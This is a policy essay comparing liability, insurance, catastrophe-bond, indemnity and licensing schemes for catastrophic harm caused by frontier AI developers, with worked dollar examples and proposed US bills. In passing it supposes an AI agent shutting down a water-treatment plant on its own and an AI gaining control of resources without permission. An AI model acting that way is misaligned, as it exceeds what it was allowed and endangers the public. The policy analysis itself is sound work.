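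Illinois's SB 3444 would have caused this problem. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and must carry $20 billion of insurance. Under strict liability, a fair premium is $200 million, and halving the risk saves the developer $100 million. If victims must prove recklessness and have a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the fair premium falls to $2 million and halving the risk saves only $1 million. Even if victims proved recklessness, the insurer might not have to pay, since policies often exclude wilful misconduct.

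A law could make the developer strictly liable up to its policy limit, require the insurer to pay, and apply the recklessness test only to harm above that limit. Premiums could then reflect the risk of disaster, even if recklessness were hard to prove.

### Catastrophe bonds

Money could also come from sources other than insurers. In the AI Frontiers article, Reti and Weil propose that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. According to Trout, Google's parent company, Alphabet, used such bonds for earthquake insurance in 2020.

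A separate legal entity sells the bond and holds the investors' money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors each year for taking the risk. If a defined catastrophe happens, the entity releases some or all of the money to fund payouts, and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond ends. Because the money is set aside in advance, payouts to victims would not depend on the developer's survival.

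The bond must specify what triggers a payment. A trigger based on court-awarded damages would match the developer's actual liability, but victims might wait years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources without permission, would allow faster payment, but it might miss a real disaster or trigger a payment when no harm occurred. The bond could also pay when AI-related losses across the industry pass a threshold. Reti and Weil suggest a combination, in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court ruling on liability releases it. That would reassure investors, but it would lose most of the speed gained by using a measurable event.

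To encourage safety, each developer's annual payment would include a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices. Nobody has yet built this index. Its designers would face the problem that Schwarcz and Wolff describe, because they would have to know which practices prevent catastrophes, and developers might improve their scores without becoming much safer.

Reti and Weil expect the first bonds to be small. They assume that five developers each pay $10 million a year and that investors demand 10 to 14 per cent of the sum at risk each year. This would raise about $350 million to $500 million, which might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 0.5 per cent of the losses from a $1 trillion disaster. The surcharge would have to be very large to matter to a developer that expected to lose $15 billion by delaying a release for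 testing.

The cover would also be expensive. If the expected loss is 2 per cent a year, as Reti and Weil assume, developers would pay five to seven times what they could expect to recover. This is partly because investors know little about the risk, and partly because many of them own shares in AI companies, which would probably also fall in an AI disaster. Reti and Weil suggest that bondholders could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. They also argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would be evidence that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It might equally mean that investors did not know how to estimate the danger.

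## Liability for harm that no firm or insurer can pay for

Insurance and catastrophe bonds might one day cover about $25 billion of a developer's liability, or 2.5% of the harm from a $1 trillion disaster. Several proposals are meant to make developers take the rest of the harm into account. They differ mainly in who would pay and when.

The developer in the earlier example has $200 billion of reachable assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The precaution that halves this chance would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, but under a $10 billion cap that victims can rarely break, it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $59.5 million.

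### Strict liability without a cap

The simplest proposal would abolish both the cap and the conduct test. It is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published in July 2026. The bill would make a frontier developer strictly liable if its models killed 100 people, seriously injured 500 or destroyed more than $1 billion of property within a year, or if they significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The thresholds resemble those in Illinois's SB 3444, but crossing them would make a developer easier to sue, whereas under SB 3444 it would protect the developer.

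The bill blocks several of the ways polluters have escaped liability. A developer could not make its customers reimburse it, because the bill voids such contracts, and it would remain liable even if a poorly funded customer ran the model. A parent company that manages the development or release of models day to day counts as a developer, so it could not easily use a subsidiary to avoid liability. A parent that stayed out of these decisions would remain protected, much as it would under *Bestfoods*. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years.

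The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory, and the *Solong* case supports this argument. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove negligence, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

Two federal drafts take a similar approach. Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It is a discussion draft, which legislators publish for comment before introducing a bill. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

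The SAFE AI Act, a broader safety bill from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, was also still a discussion draft in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would fit an AI agent that shut down a water-treatment plant on its own, but it fits a terrorist attack less well, because a model that helps design a weapon is doing what its user intended.

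Such bills would fill a gap. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts alone. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticized SB 3444, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody might be liable. The Trump administration is more confident in existing law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, think existing law would work better than new rules.

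But even a perfect liability law can't make a developer pay more than it has. Without a cap, the precaution is worth $1 billion to the developer, so the developer still would not pay $2 billion for it. That $1 billion is about 17 times the precaution's value to the developer under the breakable cap, but only a fifth of the harm the precaution prevents.

The model bill raises the amount victims can recover only when several frontier developers contributed to the same model. It makes them jointly and severally liable, so victims can collect the whole sum from any of them. If a developer with $50 billion had retrained a model released by one with $200 billion, victims could collect up to $250 billion from the two. One justification given for the bill is that customers cannot absorb or insure against such losses, yet the bill does not require developers to hold any insurance or minimum assets.

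The bill's supporters could rightly reply that a law need not solve the whole problem to be worth passing. Most imaginable AI accidents would cost less than $200 billion, and for those the bill would give this developer a full incentive to take care. For accidents that cost more, something else has to supply the rest of the incentive.

### Punitive damages for warning accidents

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages. When a developer's model causes a small accident and the developer was risking a far larger one, courts would add damages reflecting the catastrophe that could have happened, even if nobody was malicious or reckless. The developer would pay while it was still solvent, and perhaps before any catastrophe occurred.

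Suppose the model that might cause the $1 trillion disaster also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $100 million accident for the same underlying reason. The developer couldn't pay for $800 billion of the disaster's harm, which at a 1 per cent chance of disaster is an expected $8 billion. To charge the developer for that, a court would have to add $80 billion of punitive damages to the $100 million accident. A precaution that halved both risks would then save the developer about $5 billion, almost exactly the harm it prevents, so the developer would buy it even if it cost $2 billion.

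The method depends on warnings being much more common than disasters. If the small accident had only a 2 per cent chance, the punitive award would have to be $400 billion, which the developer could not pay. The method would not cover a catastrophe that came without warning.

The court would also have to estimate the risk of a disaster that did not happen. If experts for the two sides put it at 0.1 per cent and 5 per cent, the award would be $8 billion or $400 billion, depending on which estimate the court accepted. American courts would probably allow neither award, because the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. For a $100 million accident, that would limit punitive damages to about $900 million. The precaution would then be worth about $1.05 billion to the developer, hardly more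 than under strict liability alone.

A legislature could try to avoid the limit by replacing the award with a civil penalty paid to the government, like the per-barrel penalty BP paid for its oil spill. The constitutional ban on excessive fines might still apply, but a penalty schedule published in advance would give developers fair notice, which was one of the Court's concerns.

#### Hiding the warning

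A developer might also prevent the smaller accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of disaster. Suppose a filter halved the chance of the $100 million accident but left the chance of the disaster unchanged. It would prevent $5 million of expected harm, yet save the developer about $4 billion in damages. A safeguard that halved only the chance of the disaster would save it $1 billion. Punitive damages of this kind could therefore reward a developer more for making its model look safe than for reducing the risk of disaster.

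Weil partly anticipates this in his proposal. Under it, the punitive award should depend on how far the steps that would have prevented the smaller accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. The court should add little or nothing if a simple filter would have prevented the accident without reducing that risk, but the award should be large if prevention would have required better control over the model's goals. This is the right principle, but applying it requires a judge or jury to settle a technical question on which AI researchers often disagree.

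Punitive damages also don't stop concealment. A developer facing an $80 billion award over a $100 million accident could offer the victims $1 billion to settle quietly, and most would accept. Punitive damages would therefore need a duty to report incidents, with a penalty for silence that applied even if no victim sued. The SAFE AI Act would require incident reports (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Reports would help only with accidents that somebody noticed, and a developer could still avoid the kinds of use or testing that would reveal early failures.

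### Making rivals pay the rest

Another way to raise the limit on what can be paid is to draw on other companies' assets. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, the others should have to cover the rest. Friedman modelled the idea on the state funds through which American insurers cover a failed competitor's claims.

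Suppose five developers each have $200 billion, and one of them causes the $1 trillion disaster. That developer pays its $200 billion and fails. The other four pay $200 billion each, so in theory the victims recover everything. But the share prices of all five would probably have collapsed by then, and they would owe some of their cash to suppliers.

With or without the scheme, the developer that might cause the disaster would lose $200 billion in one, so halving the risk saves it $1 billion in expected losses. Under the scheme, halving the risk also saves each of its four rivals $1 billion. The combined saving of $5 billion equals the whole reduction in expected harm. If the precaution cost $2 billion, the rivals would do better to pay for it themselves than to let the developer go without it.

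They might not manage to do so. Each rival would prefer the other three to pay. They would also need to know what the developer was doing, and frontier developers guard their research closely. Friedman expects them to sign safety agreements, submit to shared audits and perhaps form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. He suggests an exemption from competition law to remove any doubt that such agreements are legal.

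His argument is more convincing for safety research. A company that invents a better way to control its models currently gains little by sharing it. Suppose a new tool would halve the risk at all five developers. Under ordinary liability, each would save $1 billion by using it. Under shared liability, each would save another $4 billion if its rivals used it too, so the inventor would have a good reason to publish it.

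Friedman considers moral hazard the most serious objection to sharing losses. He answers that rivals should pay nothing until the responsible company has exhausted its own assets. This works because, as the example shows, the company still loses everything. But he also suggests an exception for a developer on the verge of a major safety breakthrough, whose collapse might leave the world worse off. Every leading developer would claim to qualify, and the exception would weaken the threat of losing everything for the richest and best-connected companies.

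The scheme is also hard on a careful company. If each of its four rivals had a separate 1 per cent chance of causing the disaster, it would have about a 4 per cent chance of ruin through no fault of its own. Friedman suggests reducing this unfairness by making riskier companies pay larger shares, using a formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue. These are easy to measure, but they mostly reflect a developer's size. A company could lower its share by training a smaller model, but not by testing the same model more thoroughly.

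Even the whole industry may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Five developers with a combined $1 trillion could pay for about 6 percent of a disaster that size.

### Charging for the risk in advance

An annual fee avoids the ceiling because a developer can afford to pay for a small chance of a loss that it could never cover in full. Trout has proposed that the government promise to pay the damages AI developers owe for uninsurable catastrophes. Every developer would have to buy this indemnity, for a fee that depends on how dangerous the developer is.

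If the developer had a 1 per cent chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster in the coming year, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $10 billion. The precaution would cut both the expected harm and the fee to $5 billion, so the developer would save as much as society and would buy the precaution even if it cost $2 billion. If the possible harm were $5 trillion, the fee would be $50 billion and the precaution would save $25 billion. Because the fee would not depend on anyone suing, it could even reflect the risk of human extinction, which would leave no claimants or courts.

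Somebody has to estimate the risk, however, without a record of past catastrophes. Trout would survey experts, including people who work for the developers, and pay them through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will say. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. Under certain assumptions, they do best by answering honestly.

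The method rewards experts for honest answers but can't verify that their answers are right. If the experts share a blind spot, their sincere answers can still produce the wrong fee. The developers' staff also have far more at stake in the fee than in the payment for a good answer, since a survey result of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent would save their employer $9 billion a year.

Trout can fairly reply that every alternative requires the same estimate, whether a jury is setting punitive damages or a regulator is deciding whether to allow a release. A survey at least collects what insiders know before the disaster, and the developer learns which risks it must reduce to lower its fee. But reducing those risks lowers the fee only if the experts revise their estimates when a developer improves. If they ignored the precaution, the developer would pay $10 billion with or without it, and the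 fee would be just a tax on building AI.

Trout also suggests using the fund created by the fees to support safety research through quadratic financing, which matches private donations more generously when a project has more backers. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would get $12 million in public money, for a total of $16 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the project would get no public money. Developers would thus show through their donations which research they all needed.

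The indemnity could be the weakest part politically. Taxpayers would owe up to $1 trillion after a disaster, and legislators under pressure from a growing industry could keep the fees too low for years before anyone noticed, which would subsidize dangerous AI development.

### Stopping a dangerous release

Each of these proposals changes what a risk costs a developer but lets the developer decide whether to take it. A regulator can instead order a precaution or block a release, and then it matters much less whether the developer has enough assets to pay for the harm. Hashim and colleagues describe three federal bills that would give the government power to block dangerous models.

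| Bill | Who evaluates the models | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | The developer needs approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

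None of them was law in early December 2026. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, though its emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once. The Act would also let the government limit how quickly a developer's models become more capable and require human oversight of AI research. Liability is poorly suited to the dangers these measures address, because those dangers can arise inside a company before it has released anything.

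Regulation has a further advantage over damages when developers are racing. In an earlier example, delaying a release for testing cost a developer an expected $15 billion. At a 1 per cent risk, damages capped at $200 billion would have an expected cost of at most $2 billion, too little to justify the delay. If every developer had to pass the same test, none would fall behind the others by taking it. Foreign competitors would still gain, unless their own governments or an international agreement required a similar test.

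The familiar objection to regulation is that regulators know less than the companies and move more slowly. Friedman gives the example of an audit rule that applies only to models above a certain size and becomes outdated when smaller models grow dangerous. Regulators can also mistakenly block a useful model or approve a dangerous one. Placing evaluators inside the companies should reduce the first problem, although those who spend years there may come to share the company's views.

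The details of the law matter as much as whether a regulator exists. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make a dangerous release harder to prevent.

#### Penalties for executives

Criminal law can add a threat that does not depend on a company's assets, but only if individuals can be prosecuted. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. If the only defendant is the company that developed the agent, no one can be sent to prison, and a criminal fine, like damages, can't collect more than the company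 has.

A prison sentence for recklessly causing a disaster would raise most of the problems of a conduct test. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what an executive knew, and executives would have a stronger reason not to find out. An offence that did not depend on a disaster would work better. A law could require the chief executive to sign a statement that the company had run every required test and disclosed the results, and make it a crime to knowingly sign a false one. American chief executives already sign similar statements about their companies' accounts. Such a law might make executives overcautious, but they would know exactly what they had to do to avoid prosecution. It would not cover an executive who ran every test and then openly accepted a terrible risk, so a regulator would still need the power to block the release.

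### What fits with a breakable cap

The proposals differ in how well they would work beside a cap of $10 billion with a recklessness exception.

| Proposal | When money changes hands | Value of the precaution to the developer, without a cap | Effect of adding the breakable cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped strict liability | After a judgment | $1 billion | Contradicts it |
| Punitive damages | After a smaller accident | About $5 billion, if courts allow the full award | Compatible only if the cap excludes them |
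| Shared residual liability | After the responsible company runs out of money | $1 billion, plus $1 billion to each of four rivals | Leaves very little to share |
| Government indemnity | Every year, before any harm | $5 billion | Makes the cap redundant |
| Licensing | No damages needed | Not relevant if the regulator requires it | Compatible |

A cap weakens shared liability most. A developer with $200 billion can pay damages capped at $10 billion by itself, so its rivals would owe something only if victims overcame the cap by proving recklessness. With a 1 per cent chance of that, halving the developer's risk would save each rival $10 million, compared with $1 billion if there were no cap, and few companies would police a competitor for so little. Friedman acknowledges more generally that his scheme depends on courts finding companies liable.

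A statute that caps liability could still allow punitive damages above the cap, but it would have to exempt them explicitly. If the $10 billion cap applied to punitive damages, it would remove seven-eighths of the $80 billion award. An exemption would leave developers with a large financial incentive to respond to warnings, even though the cap would limit their liability for the catastrophe itself.

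An indemnity would replace the cap, because a developer that had paid $10 billion in advance for its risk would have no further liability to limit. A conduct test could still let the government, after paying the victims, recover what it could from a developer that had lied to the experts who set its fee. The government would have to show that the company had hidden something it knew, which could be easier to prove from the company's own records than a belief that disaster was probable.

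Licensing is the most natural policy to pair with a breakable cap. Nuclear power already combines a licence with capped liability and compulsory insurance. A serious breach of the licence could remove the cap, as a breach of federal safety rules does under the Oil Pollution Act. But a developer that kept to its licence would have a strong argument that it was not reckless, so its cap would be very hard to break. If the regulator had approved a model that should not have been released, the victims would share only the capped $10 billion.
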